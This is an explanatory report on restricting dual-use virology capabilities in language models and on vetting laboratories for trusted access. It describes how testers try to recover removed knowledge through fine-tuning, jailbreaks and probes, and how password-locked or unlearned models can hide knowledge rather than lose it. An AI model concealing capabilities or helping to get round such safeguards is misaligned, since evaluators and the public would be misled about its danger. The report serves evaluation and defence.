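A laboratory that needs access in late 2026 will get relaxed safeguards, because the research methods are not ready. For a developer planning a future model, GRAM and adapters look the most promising of these methods. Both can produce several profiles without a full training run for each, and let the developer keep the restricted weights out of the public's copy. Adapters are simpler when customers need one domain at a time or new domains will be added later. GRAM is better when customers need combinations of domains or much of the training text has no labels. Tiered models are the only option designed for a developer that wants to publish all the weights and still reserve a capability for vetted users.

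In the column on leaked weights, the protection listed for filtered models, adapters and GRAM covers only the public's copy. A thief who stole the laboratory's copy would also get the restricted knowledge.

| Switch | Training cost | Number of profiles | Fineness of control | Protection if the weights leak | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards around one model | No change to the main model, but classifiers need retraining | Many, through exemptions | As fine as the classifiers are accurate | None | In commercial use |
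| Separately filtered models | One full run per profile, or less with branching | One per model | Best for broad domains | Moderate, since fine-tuning can restore the knowledge | Filtering is in use, mostly to make one model safer for everyone |
| GRAM | About one ordinary run | 16 with four modules, six of them measured | One domain per module, fixed before training | Similar to filtering in small tests | Research, up to 5 billion parameters |
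| Adapters on a filtered base | About one ordinary run | One per adapter, with losses when combined | One domain per adapter, with new ones possible later | Similar to filtering in small tests | Research as a capability switch, up to 5 billion parameters |
| Password in the prompt | Fine-tuning only | Usually two, locked and unlocked | Everything, or a chosen field in SudoLM | Very little | Research, now mainly of historical interest |
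| Tiered language models | About 5% extra computing, plus slightly slower learning | One per key, with up to three keys tested | Ranked tiers, each including those below | Good in three small tests, none if the key leaks | Research, up to 650 million parameters |
| Changing activations | None | Several classes of permission | By class of permission | None | Research |
| Reduced rank | Fine-tuning of a finished model | Vast in theory, few of them useful | Poor on questions kept out of the search | None | Research, up to 1.7 billion parameters |

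## Testing that a capability switched off is gone

The ratings for leaked weights in the table above rest on experiments in which researchers tried to restore a missing capability, a process called elicitation. Developers need it because a model that answers virology questions badly may still have the knowledge to answer them well. The tester first decides what to assume the adversary can do, then measures the capability with the switch off, tries to elicit it, and measures it again.

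### What the adversary has

| Adversary's access | How it comes about | What the tester should try |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | An ordinary account | Reworded questions, jailbreaks, worked examples, supplied documents and search tools |
| Fine-tuning through the developer's service | A customer uploads training data, and the developer keeps the weights | The same, after fine-tuning on harmless text and on restricted text |
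| The weights | Theft, or publication by the developer | The same, after long fine-tuning and direct changes to the model's activations |

If a weak adversary fails to recover a switched-off capability, that is no evidence that a stronger one would also fail. Vanagas and colleagues, for example, limit their claims to users who send the model questions, because their rank dials do not withstand changes to the model's weights.

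A fine-tuning test is useful even if the public can never fine-tune the model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that nobody can try every jailbreak. RMU, a well-known unlearning method, resisted many automated attacks but failed against attacks that people wrote by hand. If fine-tuning shows that the knowledge is still in the weights, an undiscovered jailbreak might reach it.

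The switch in commercial use leaves the virology capability in the public configuration by design, so testing for its absence is pointless. A tester can only measure how hard it is to get past the safeguards. Tests for absence make sense for filtered models, removable modules and other switches inside the weights.

Customers who fine-tune through the developer's service can also undo a removal by accident. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 6.9 billion parameters on ordinary encyclopedia text. Some had a safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of restricted text. Fine-tuning quickly disabled this safeguard, but it did not increase knowledge of dangerous biology in models trained on filtered data. A hospital that fine-tuned a public model on its own letters could therefore weaken circuit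 breaking without meaning to.

If fine-tuning weakens the removal of a capability, a developer that keeps the weights can repair some of the damage. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the unlearning methods it tested withstood 200 steps of fine-tuning, but that repeating the unlearning afterwards restored part of its effect. The tester should therefore examine the fine-tuned model that the customer receives, after any such repair.

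### Measuring the capability with the switch off

Multiple-choice tests can make a model seem to know more than it does. On WMDP's hazardous biology questions, always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of the 1,273. They also made a version that showed the model each option separately and compared the probability the model assigned to each one. On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance.

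A score well below chance, which is 25% on four-option questions, is also a warning that the knowledge remains, because the model has to recognise the right answer to avoid it. Vanagas and colleagues gave their search no credit for pushing a score below chance, since that would have rewarded hiding the knowledge over removing it.

### GRAM's recovery test

Roland and colleagues tested their 800-million-parameter models by fine-tuning a copy of each on text from the domains it was supposed to lack. For each domain, they used 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about half a million tokens, which is 1.3% of the domain's original training text. They made up to 200 training passes through this sample, stopped when predictions on separate text no longer improved, and recorded the best result.

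The experiment on children's stories used a smaller budget of 128 sequences per topic and 75 training steps. The table shows the compute ratio (the share of a reference model's training needed to predict the text equally well) for the topics that were switched off.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.69 | 0.77 |
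| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |

MaxEnt is an unlearning method. It trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token in restricted text.

The filtered models had not been trained on any stories about the missing topics, so their rise of 0.09 shows how much a model can learn from the fine-tuning sample alone. GRAM rose by the same amount, which suggests that little knowledge of those topics remained after its modules were deleted. MaxEnt ended almost level with a model trained on all the data. The sample was far too small to teach a filtered model that much, so most of the knowledge must still have been in MaxEnt's weights. On virology and the other real domains, fine-tuning again reversed most of MaxEnt's effect but less of GRAM's.

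Without the filtered models, the rise from 0.77 to 0.86 could mean either that the model was recovering hidden knowledge or that it was learning the topic for the first time. But developers adopt GRAM to avoid training a filtered model of the same size, so a developer of a very large model would probably have to make this comparison on smaller models and assume that the result carries over.

### What the small budget leaves unproved

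Roland and colleagues say their half-million-token attack represents a limited adversary, and they expect that a larger attack would partly restore the capability even in a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with about 600 times as much text (305 million tokens over 10,000 steps), and the models remained substantially resistant. However, each attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a well-funded group could go much further.

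No published test of GRAM has been that large. In such a test, GRAM might do worse than filtering, because half of the virology batches also updated the weights that stay in the public's copy. Any traces those batches left could give an attacker a head start that 512 sequences are too few to reveal.

The budget also complicates the finding that larger models recover less. The sample stayed the same size while the training text grew, so by the published proportions it fell from about 22% of each domain's text for the 50-million-parameter model to 0.2% for the 5-billion-parameter one. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that this shrinking share partly explains the trend. A fairer test would use a larger attack budget for larger models.

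*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that larger models need less fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to regain a missing capability. Filtering was still harder to undo than unlearning, but how much harder depended on the filter. At 1.8 billion parameters, regaining the capability took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens after filtering out individual tokens as after RMU, an unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as many after filtering out whole documents.

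### Hidden knowledge and absent knowledge

Deeb and Roger define removal with an example. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose the true date had been 1949, and the model had learned that instead. If an unlearning method really removes the fact, the weights afterwards should be no different in any predictable way, so nobody could work out from them which date the model had learned. In mathematical terms, the weights after unlearning and the answer share no information:

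$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

Here $\theta$ is the original weights, $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning, and $Y$ is the answer.

Nobody can calculate directly whether unlearning has removed information from a large model or only hidden it, so researchers test this with facts that cannot be guessed from one another. They apply unlearning to all the facts, fine-tune the model on four-fifths of them, and ask it about the rest. The fine-tuning cannot teach the withheld facts, so if the model's answers about them improve, that information must still have been in the model after unlearning.

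They summarise the result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy on withheld facts after fine-tuning}}{\text{original model's accuracy on withheld facts after fine-tuning}}$$

Suppose the original model gets 70% of the withheld questions right, and the unlearned model gets 30% before fine-tuning and 63% after. The recovery rate is 63 divided by 70, or 90%. Even if the knowledge were completely removed, the rate would be about 36% (25 divided by 70), because guessing among four options gets 25% of the questions right.

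The recovery rate for facts the models had learned in their original training was above 88% with all three unlearning methods in the main experiment, including RMU. The test would be invalid if the fine-tuning taught the models the withheld facts. To check this, Deeb and Roger ran the test with invented birthdays on a model that had never seen them, and accuracy reached only 31.2%.

They also checked that the attack could recover knowledge they knew was there. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on invented birthdays, then trained the second half to hide some of those birthdays. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and fine-tuning on other hidden birthdays quickly brought it back to 83%. Testers who report that an attack recovered nothing should first show that it can recover knowledge known to be hidden in a model. The password-locked models described earlier would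 also work for this check.

Invented facts can also make a method look better than it is. When Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied ordinary unlearning, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. Knowledge from fine-tuning may be stored less deeply and be easier to erase. El Feghali and colleagues used invented biographies to test recovery in their tiered language models, which is a reason to be careful with their results. Their method locks knowledge away instead of unlearning it, but it still needs a test on real knowledge from the model's main training.

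Other research mostly agrees that unlearning is weak. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports the conclusion that existing methods are about as fragile as refusal training, because both mainly hide knowledge. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found that none of the well-known methods it tested could prevent relearning once the attacker had tried enough learning rates. The learning rate controls how far each training step changes the model's weights. If a developer tries only one learning rate and the capability doesn't return, that is therefore very weak evidence that it is gone.

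Some newer methods do better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports less recovery in both biology and cybersecurity when its technique is added to earlier ones. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), an ordinary unlearned model answered 63% of the test questions correctly after fine-tuning on 60 examples of hazardous biology, while one with the new protection answered 36% correctly. That is a considerable improvement, but 60 examples is a tiny attack. These methods may eventually be useful for models that developers have already trained, but nobody should rely on them yet to keep knowledge of virology from someone who has the weights.

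### Reading the model's activations

A tester can also use a probe to try to read the right answer from the model's activations. If the model answers wrongly but the probe still finds the right answer, the switch has hidden the knowledge without removing it.

Vanagas and colleagues used probes to examine their rank dials. For comparison, they shuffled the full model's answer letters after it had finished computing, which made its answers wrong but left its knowledge intact. They then measured how much more each restriction lowered the accuracy of the model's answers than the accuracy of the probe, as a percentage of the same gap in the shuffled model. A result near 0% suggests that the restriction removed the capability, and a result near 100% suggests that it hid it.

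| Restriction | Questions used to choose the restriction | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 11% | 13% |
| Chemistry | 53% | 7% |
| Cybersecurity | 15% | −5% |

About half of the chemistry effect looked like hiding on the first set of questions, but almost all of this apparent hiding disappeared on the questions the researchers had held out until the end. The chemistry probe was also too weak to interpret by itself. Even with the full model, it found the correct answer to only 34.3% of the questions, while the model itself answered 47.8% correctly.

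The restrictions also had less effect on questions that weren't used to choose them. The chemistry restriction lowered the hazardous chemistry score by 16.0 points on the questions used to choose it and by 5.3 on the others. In the second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the chemistry restriction lowered the score by about 7 points on the questions used to choose it but raised it by about 4 on the others.

Vanagas and colleagues tried to detect hiding without looking inside the model, by checking whether a restriction lost some of its effect when combined with others. On the first set of questions, the results had a correlation of 0.88 with those from the probes. On the held-out set, the correlation was −0.39, which could easily have been chance, and they reported that the method had failed. A developer who had tested only on the first set would have wrongly concluded that it worked.

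The researchers conclude from the held-out results in the table that the restrictions remove knowledge instead of hiding it. But when they put a probe at every layer, they found that the hazardous knowledge passed through all the restricted layers and was still readable at the last one. These findings seem to contradict each other, and by the researchers' own reasoning, the probe result looks more like hiding than removal.

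The restriction's small effect explains much of this. On the held-out questions, the biology restriction lowered the model's score by only 3.8 of the 40.1 points by which the full model beat guessing. The conclusion about removal applies to those 3.8 points, where the probe's accuracy fell along with the model's. Because the restriction never suppressed the knowledge behind the other 36 or so points, a probe should find that knowledge at the last layer. With an effect this small, the experiment cannot show whether a restriction strong enough to protect anyone would remove the knowledge or hide it.

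A probe reads only what the model computes for a particular question, so it can miss knowledge that remains in the weights. Deeb and Roger note that probes find little in models treated with RMU, even though jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge. Although detecting knowledge with a probe is good evidence that the model has it, finding nothing is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

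### When the user brings the knowledge

A model whose weights contain no virology can still use virology text that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and models trained on filtered data answered them well when given the abstracts. Circuit breaking prevented the models from doing this, even when the answer was in the text. But no defense they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

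The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the test mainly measured reading comprehension. It does not show that a filtered model could combine fifty papers into a working plan. A search tool may also add little danger if a person could run the same search. The risk is greater if the model can find and connect material that the user would not have understood.

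In a hosted service, a model's ability to use supplied text could even be helpful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge only when it serves trusted users. When serving the diagnostic laboratory, the model would then draw its knowledge of virology from documents. The developer could easily withdraw access, though the model might reason less well about virology than one that had learned the subject in training.

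A capable model may also work out facts it was never taught. If it knows that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Clara's father, it can still deduce that Anna is Clara's grandmother after that fact is deleted. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this with family relationships and found that removing a single fact can require removing more than ten others. None of the four methods tested could remove most of the necessary facts while keeping most of the rest. Virology follows less strict rules than family relationships, but its facts can also be partly deduced from general biology and chemistry, which the public model has to keep.

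In an online discussion of GRAM, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues argue that removing a capability is still worthwhile when a model can relearn it from material a user feeds in. An attacker would have to feed in a great deal of virology, which takes computing power and gives the developer a chance to notice. This is a good argument when the model is a hosted service, but it does not help once the attacker has a copy of the weights, because nobody is watching the inputs. It also gets weaker if a model keeps learning while in use, since the developer would then have to test it repeatedly.

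### Is the laboratory's configuration good enough?

A switch can also fail by giving the laboratory too little of the capability. GRAM's compute ratio of about 0.98 on virology does not rule this out, because it measures only how well the model predicts papers.

The laboratory's own past work is probably the best material for this test. The laboratory could collect cases in which one of its experiments failed and staff later found the cause, using only unpublished ones so that the model cannot have read the answers. The public configuration, the laboratory's configuration and the full model would each attempt every case, and specialists would grade the answers without knowing which configuration had produced them. If the laboratory's configuration does no better than the public one, the access is not worth its conditions. If it falls well short of the full model, the profile is too narrow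 or the switch has damaged a capability the work needs.

Scores based on fewer cases are less certain. Deeb and Roger tested 157 withheld facts in two runs, which left an uncertainty of up to 5.5 percentage points. With 30 archived cases, the uncertainty on each score would be up to about 18 points, so the laboratory could detect only a large difference.

The tester also has to check whether switching on virology changed anything else. Hazardous cybersecurity capabilities should be as hard to elicit in the laboratory's configuration as in the public one, and the model should be as good at writing, statistics and ordinary biology. For a similar reason, O'Brien and colleagues measured school and college biology separately from hazardous biology. They left exam questions on virology and medical genetics out of the ordinary set because these overlapped too much with the material they had removed.

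### A reviewer's checklist

An outside reviewer, such as a regulator or a biosecurity institute, should ask the developer for:

1. **The adversary.** Which kind of access did each test assume, and how much text, computing and money did the attacker have? How many learning rates did the tester try?
2. **Scores before and after elicitation.** These should come with the same scores for a model that never saw the restricted text, or for smaller versions of both if the full comparison costs too much.
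3. **Proof that the attack works.** The tester should have recovered knowledge from a model that was known to be hiding it.
4. **Held-out questions.** Someone other than the team that tuned the switch should have kept them, and the developer should state how often anyone looked at the results.
5. **Questions that match the danger.** They should cover practical problems as well as facts, resist guessing, and give separate results for each important family of viruses.
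6. **Supplied knowledge.** How does the public configuration perform with relevant papers in the prompt and its search tools on, and after fine-tuning combined with both?
7. **The finished product.** The tests should use the model after it has learned to follow instructions, and the developer should repeat them after each update or customer fine-tuning.
8. **Every combination on offer.** This includes what two customers could learn by pooling their answers.
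9. **The laboratory's results.** Can its configuration do the work that justified the access, and are the other restricted capabilities still off?
10. **Failed tests and withdrawn claims.** The reviewer should also have enough access to run an attack that the developer did not choose.

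## Verifying the laboratory and its staff

A switch that passes every test can still enable misuse if the developer turns it on for the wrong people. Before turning on dual-use capabilities for a laboratory, the developer has to establish that the institution exists and is competent, that the applicant belongs to it, that the project is legitimate, and that the laboratory can keep the access secure.

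Evidence of a laboratory's legitimacy, or of its staff's affiliation, competence or intentions, often doesn't help establish the others, or whether the laboratory keeps its access secure. A company register shows that a firm exists, but almost anyone can register a firm. A university email address shows that its owner belongs to the university, but people in every department have one. A virologist's publications are good evidence of her competence but not of her intentions. An honest, skilled group with an excellent project may still have poor security, such as one password shared among twelve people.

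Because no document can prove good intentions, a reviewer can only check that the parts of an application are consistent with each other, confirm some of them with people the applicant does not control, and make sure that the applicant would lose something by lying.

### OpenAI's application form

OpenAI opens its mainline models to vetted organisations through its Trusted Access for Biology Research programme. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is both the application form and the contract. Applicants need a verifiable identity, an affiliation with the organisation and the authority to apply on its behalf. Their research purpose must also fit the institution's mission, so a maker of dental equipment that asked about viral surface proteins would need to explain why. OpenAI can request further documents before approval and throughout the access period.

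The permitted purposes include diagnostic and vaccine development, public-health work, bioinformatics and supervised teaching, but a customer may use the programme only for the activities in its own approved application. If the diagnostic laboratory applied for help with comparing virus sequences, it could not later use the same approval for a project on growing viruses.

The security conditions mostly address insiders who misuse their legitimate access. The organisation must have misconduct policies with a way to report problems, regularly review who has access, and run background checks where appropriate. It must also split sensitive duties between people and name someone to watch for insider threats and oversee the access.

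Applicants confirm these controls by ticking boxes and warranting that the answers are true. A false answer is a material breach of contract, and most customers must also cover third-party claims if someone uses their credentials in violation of the terms. These terms give a hospital or university a strong reason to be honest, but they have much less effect on a front company, which has no reputation to protect and may have no assets.

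OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program is harder for a small laboratory to join than Trusted Access. OpenAI limits the program to select institutions that already have service agreements and tells them to apply through their account representative. It considers their biosafety and security controls and intended use. The Trusted Access form doesn't require a signed agreement, because OpenAI's standard terms apply to customers without one.

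### GPT-Rosalind and the biodefence programme

OpenAI refers applicants who want its most capable biology models to GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life-science research. Laboratories have to apply for it separately.

OpenAI widened access to the model on 29 May 2026, according to Buntz's *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (2026). The expansion sponsors outside developers who are building tools against biological threats, and gives access to selected US government and allied partners with approved public-health and biodefence missions.

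OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* invites universities, non-profits, government-affiliated groups and mission-driven companies worldwide to apply to the sponsorship programme. One of the first developers, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, is building software that screens DNA orders by what a sequence does. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is using AI to help design and evaluate treatments and other countermeasures for emerging threats. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, also has access.

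The diagnostic laboratory could reasonably argue that better outbreak tests have a clear public benefit. But sponsorship is a competition as well as a safety check, so OpenAI could turn down a trustworthy laboratory because its project was too small. A laboratory that only wants fewer of its questions blocked would do better with the Trusted Access form. OpenAI does not define a "qualified" applicant in the announcement, and an unknown company can infer little about its own chances from the acceptance of a national laboratory.

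### Anthropic's verification programme

Checks on scientists can be narrow, as they were in a much less sensitive scheme run by Anthropic. After launching a research product in June 2026, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. Applicants had to lead a research group, as a principal investigator or in an equivalent post, at an academic or non-profit institution. Once Anthropic had verified them, they could add the rest of their laboratory.

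These subscriptions did not unlock restricted biology, and biology and chemistry researchers could still use only Opus models. Anthropic treated being a real scientist and being cleared for advanced virology as separate matters, which seems right. The scheme would also have excluded a private diagnostic company, however good its staff were.

In the same announcement, Anthropic said it was working with the US government on a programme to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models and had enrolled the first participants. By late November, Anthropic was inviting life-science researchers to apply for Mythos 5.2 through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Its product page doesn't list what an organisation has to prove, so a small laboratory can't tell whether it would need a biosafety committee, a government grant or a list of publications. It should ask before spending weeks on an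 application.

### Matching the checks to the risk

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has published a more detailed scheme than either company, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). It sets out the checks a developer should make before sharing a tool such as a protein-design model, and draws on six case studies, interviews with 15 other people and a workshop. Carter and Butchello present the checks as guidance for developers to adapt, and have not measured how well the checks catch dishonest applicants.

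The right check depends on the tool's risk and on how the user gets access. A developer that hosts the model can watch for misuse and cut off access, but it cannot take back a model that a user has downloaded. For example, anyone can use a hosted version of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, but only academic and other non-commercial users can download the weights.

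Carter and Butchello therefore ask for less proof when the developer hosts the tool. For hosted access to a tool at any risk level above the lowest, they would require the same check as for downloading a tool one level lower.

| Risk level | Example | To download the full model | To use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will bind to other molecules | No check | No check |
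| 2, low | Learns from a wide range of protein or genome sequences, with no laboratory validation | Identity and affiliation | No check |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Also a reason to use the tool | Identity and affiliation |
| 4, high | Learns from genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data on what their variants do | Also a specific project that needs the tool | Identity, affiliation and a reason |

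The identity and affiliation check is light. An automated system confirms an email address or phone number, and the developer looks for a link to a suitable institution or group. GISAID, a database of influenza and other virus sequences, has a similar check.

When users must also have a reason for access, the developer confirms their identity more carefully, through a call or an official ID. It then looks for signs that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications, conference talks or a job at a company with a relevant mission. For a specific project, it also examines grant documents or evidence of institutional oversight, or speaks to a colleague who knows the plans.

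This framework covers tools trained on biological data, so a general model such as Mythos does not fit neatly into it. If a developer treated a hosted configuration with advanced virology as level 4, it would verify the laboratory's identity, affiliation and reason, but not its project plan. This check seems too light, because Carter and Butchello justify it by the developer's continuing oversight, which can include screening each request, but a trusted access programme relaxes some of that screening. The developer should therefore also see a project plan, at least before it enables the most sensitive categories, such as changing how well a virus spreads.

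Carter and Butchello also warn that the usual signs of legitimacy favour established, well-resourced institutions over newer and poorer ones. Older and richer laboratories accumulate more publications and grants, while an honest laboratory may have neither. One of the people they interviewed wanted a human reviewer, rather than automated checks, to assess the evidence.

*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by an academic who serves on promotion committees, praises the framework but doubts that university laboratories will adopt it. Promotion committees reward scientists for releasing code and weights openly, and most would give little credit for a managed release. If university groups publish capable virology tools without restrictions, even perfect vetting by OpenAI and Anthropic will control access to only some of the available tools.

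### Know your customer, for biology

Know-your-customer rules require banks to confirm who their customers are, refuse those under sanctions and watch for suspicious transactions. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose a version for biological AI because nobody can yet predict reliably from a sequence whether a new protein would be dangerous. Software can compare a design with known pathogens, but it misses threats that don't resemble them. They therefore argue that a developer should rely more on knowing who is using the model.

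Their scheme has three tiers:

1. **Institutional gatekeeping.** Researchers apply through their own institution, which confirms their identity and role and vouches for the proposed use. The company or group hosting the model keeps a list of institutions whose approval it accepts.
2. **Output screening.** Software flags answers that resemble known pathogens or hazardous functions, and a person compares them with the researcher's declared purpose.
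3. **Behavioural monitoring.** The host looks for patterns over time that do not fit the declared purpose, and a person decides whether to suspend access.

An institution's biosafety committee, federal funding and compliance record can all count in its favour, and riskier models require stricter standards. The host also refuses anyone on US sanctions and terrorism lists or with a conviction under biological weapons laws. These exclusions are easy to apply consistently, but they cover only people a government has already identified.

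In the second tier, the reviewer can compare what a researcher generates with the project description. If a researcher developing an influenza vaccine generates something like a viral protein, the reviewer can see why and let the work continue. The same output from someone who applied to study mitochondrial genomes would need an explanation. A vague description such as "infectious disease research" would make this comparison almost useless, so the developer should insist on a specific one.

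Scientists without an institutional affiliation can still get access if an institution sponsors them. The sponsor vets the scientist, takes responsibility for oversight and risks its own standing with the host. Feldman and colleagues also treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk, but this is weak evidence because a university might refuse when its lawyers are cautious or nobody there knows the applicant.

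They acknowledge that a well-resourced state could create a front institution, and that no access system fully solves the insider problem. They see the scheme's main strengths as deterring people acting alone and making misuse harder. These strengths fit poorly with the evidence on uplift, which gives more reason to worry about capable, well-funded groups than about lone beginners. Feldman and colleagues point out that banks sometimes uncover criminals who hide behind layers of companies. But governments require banks to investigate their customers and can compel people to hand over records, and an AI developer has no comparable powers.

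### Credentials that laboratories already have

A developer could save itself and its applicants work by accepting checks others have already made, but each existing credential certifies something different from what the developer needs to verify.

| Credential | What it helps to establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US select-agent registration | The laboratory may hold certain dangerous agents and controls who can reach them | Whether the project needs the model, and whether the laboratory's computer accounts are secure |
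| Institutional biosafety committee | The institution has a body that reviews hazardous research | Whether the committee has reviewed this project |
| Acceptance by a synthetic DNA supplier | The supplier found the customer acceptable for a particular order | Whether the customer should have broader help with virology |
| Research grant | A funder has examined the project and the people | Whether the group can prevent misuse by its own staff |
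| Certificate to test patient samples | The laboratory does real diagnostic work | Whether it is competent in research |

Select agents are dangerous pathogens and toxins whose possession the US government regulates. Feldman and colleagues explain that laboratories working with them must register, name a responsible official and control access. Federal law also bars some people from the materials, and the Department of Justice carries out a security risk assessment of individuals before the institution decides who gets access. No other credential in the table includes a government check on each person.

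Many good applicants would not have this registration. A laboratory that repairs genetic tests using sequence data may never hold a regulated virus, so requiring registration would exclude some of the lower-risk applicants. A registered laboratory may also pose more risk than its credential suggests, because a dishonest employee there has access to dangerous material and could gain more from a model's advice than someone who has only a computer.

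Institutional biosafety committees are more common, but their remit has gaps. The current US guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) concern recombinant and synthetic genetic material, so work with natural viruses can fall outside them. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a new policy that would cover all biohazards and strengthen the committees, with comments open until 19 October. If NIH adopts the policy, a committee's approval will cover more of what a biosecurity reviewer cares about. Committee members can judge whether an experiment is safe for the people in the building, but they will have to learn to assess AI before they can judge what a model's answers could enable elsewhere.

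Synthetic DNA suppliers have the most relevant experience, because they also sell something useful to both vaccine researchers and attackers. Under US guidance from 2024, they should compare orders with sequences of concern and verify their customers. According to Carter and Butchello, the best practice for a harmless sequence is to check that the customer has an institutional affiliation. For a sequence that resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, suppliers often want the signature of the institution's biosafety officer and documents about the institution.

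A past order for harmless DNA is therefore poor evidence of trustworthiness, while approval for a risky order is much better evidence. An AI developer could adopt the signature requirement by asking the biosafety officer to approve the particular use of the model.

Carter and Butchello accept lighter checks for AI tools because a tool supplies only a design, and someone still has to make the physical material. That is a fair reason to require less than a DNA supplier does. But a developer should not rely on DNA screening to catch its own mistakes. As Feldman and colleagues note, a user could have the sequence made abroad, and much of the help a general model offers, such as advice on growing a virus, involves no DNA order.

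### Who should do the checking

**The developer** knows what each capability can do and can see how customers use it. It usually knows much less about how laboratories work. It also has a financial incentive to approve customers, but a bad approval could cause a scandal. Small developers may also lack the resources to keep verifying users. In one of Carter and Butchello's case studies, a small organisation that wanted to share a risky tool worried about the staff time needed to verify each user and the legal fees for its agreements.

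The institution is best placed to check its own people. A university knows whether someone works there, who supervises them and whether colleagues have raised concerns. But it also wants its researchers to succeed, and it can't see what they ask the model. Feldman and colleagues therefore have the institution vet the researcher while the host vets the institution. This works badly for very small organisations, because the director of a nine-person company, for example, would be vouching for themselves.

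A third party could verify a laboratory once and let several developers rely on the result. Carter and Butchello suggest shared platforms for biological tools, perhaps run by a funder or a research network that already knows its members. CEPI has committed to such a platform for its own tools. A shared platform would spare applicants from sending the same documents to every company and make decisions more consistent. But it would be expensive to run, and one mistaken approval could give an impostor access to every participating model.

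**A government** can consult criminal and security records that a company cannot see, so it is the most likely of the four to recognise a front institution. Feldman and colleagues would reserve federal vetting for the riskiest models, because it would need dedicated money and staff. Some scientists might also stay away. One person told Carter and Butchello that researchers may hesitate to identify themselves to a platform for fear that their interests will expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. Applicants from other countries may not trust a US government process either.

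A sensible arrangement would divide the work according to what each party can judge. The institution would verify its staff, an outside body would verify the institution, and the developer would decide which capabilities the project needs. Government checks would be worth the delay for the few categories of capability that could do the most damage.

### One small laboratory applies

Suppose the diagnostic laboratory is a private company that has nine staff and designs genetic tests for hospitals. It wants to use a model to find out why its main test misses two strains of a virus and to predict which mutations will cause the test to fail next. The company works only with sequences and non-infectious samples. It has no biosafety committee, select-agent registration or recent publications, and a freelancer analyses its sequence data.

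The reviewer finds the company in the official register and checks its owners and directors against sanctions lists. She then phones a hospital that buys the company's tests, using the number on the hospital's own website. The hospital confirms that it has used the tests for four years and that the latest one is missing infections. The call is stronger evidence than anything on the company's website because the company doesn't control what the hospital tells her.

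The director applies because she has the authority to sign for the company. She shows an identity document on a video call and explains how the test works, which gives the reviewer some evidence of her competence. The freelancer uses a personal email address, so the company gives him a company account and accepts responsibility for him in writing. The director requests access for three named people instead of all nine.

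The company sends the sequences of the missed strains and the results of the failed tests, with patient details removed. The developer switches on sequence comparison. The diagnostic laboratory's profile listed predicting mutations as doubtful, so the reviewer allows it only for the viruses the company already tests for. Help with growing viruses stays off because the company has nowhere to grow them.

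A company this small can't divide duties as a national laboratory would. Instead, the director could approve each account and ask an outside biosafety adviser to review the list of users every few months. OpenAI's form does not specify whether OpenAI would accept this arrangement, so the company would have to ask. The director should also talk to her insurer before signing, because OpenAI's terms could require the company to pay for claims caused by a misused account.

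On this evidence, the reviewer should approve the application with the narrow profile. The company has no publications, committee or grant, and one user is a freelancer with a personal email address, but these facts reflect the company's size and line of business rather than its honesty. A hurried reviewer could easily refuse the application because of them, and the hospital's patients would continue to get false negative results.

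Carter and Butchello's guidance would help here because it lets a developer accept a reasonable explanation when the usual evidence is missing. If the developer refuses access, it should also tell the company which evidence would change the decision. The company might then persuade the hospital to sponsor it.

Suppose a different applicant has bought a diagnostic company that stopped trading two years ago. The company's registration, website and old certificate for testing patient samples are all genuine. The new owner hires a qualified biologist and submits almost the same project, but wants to find mutations that would keep an outbreak from showing up in hospital tests. A reviewer who checks only documents would approve the application.

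The narrow profile wouldn't prevent this harm, because the attacker wants the same capability that the honest company needs. The reviewer's best chance is to notice the recent change of ownership, ask for results from real failed tests and find that no hospital uses the product. A patient state could fake some of this evidence, though it would need a real customer or an accomplice inside a hospital.

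A developer can also wrongly approve an application from an honest company. If the freelancer secretly planned to misuse the model, nothing in the application would reveal it, so the developer would have to detect the misuse after granting access.

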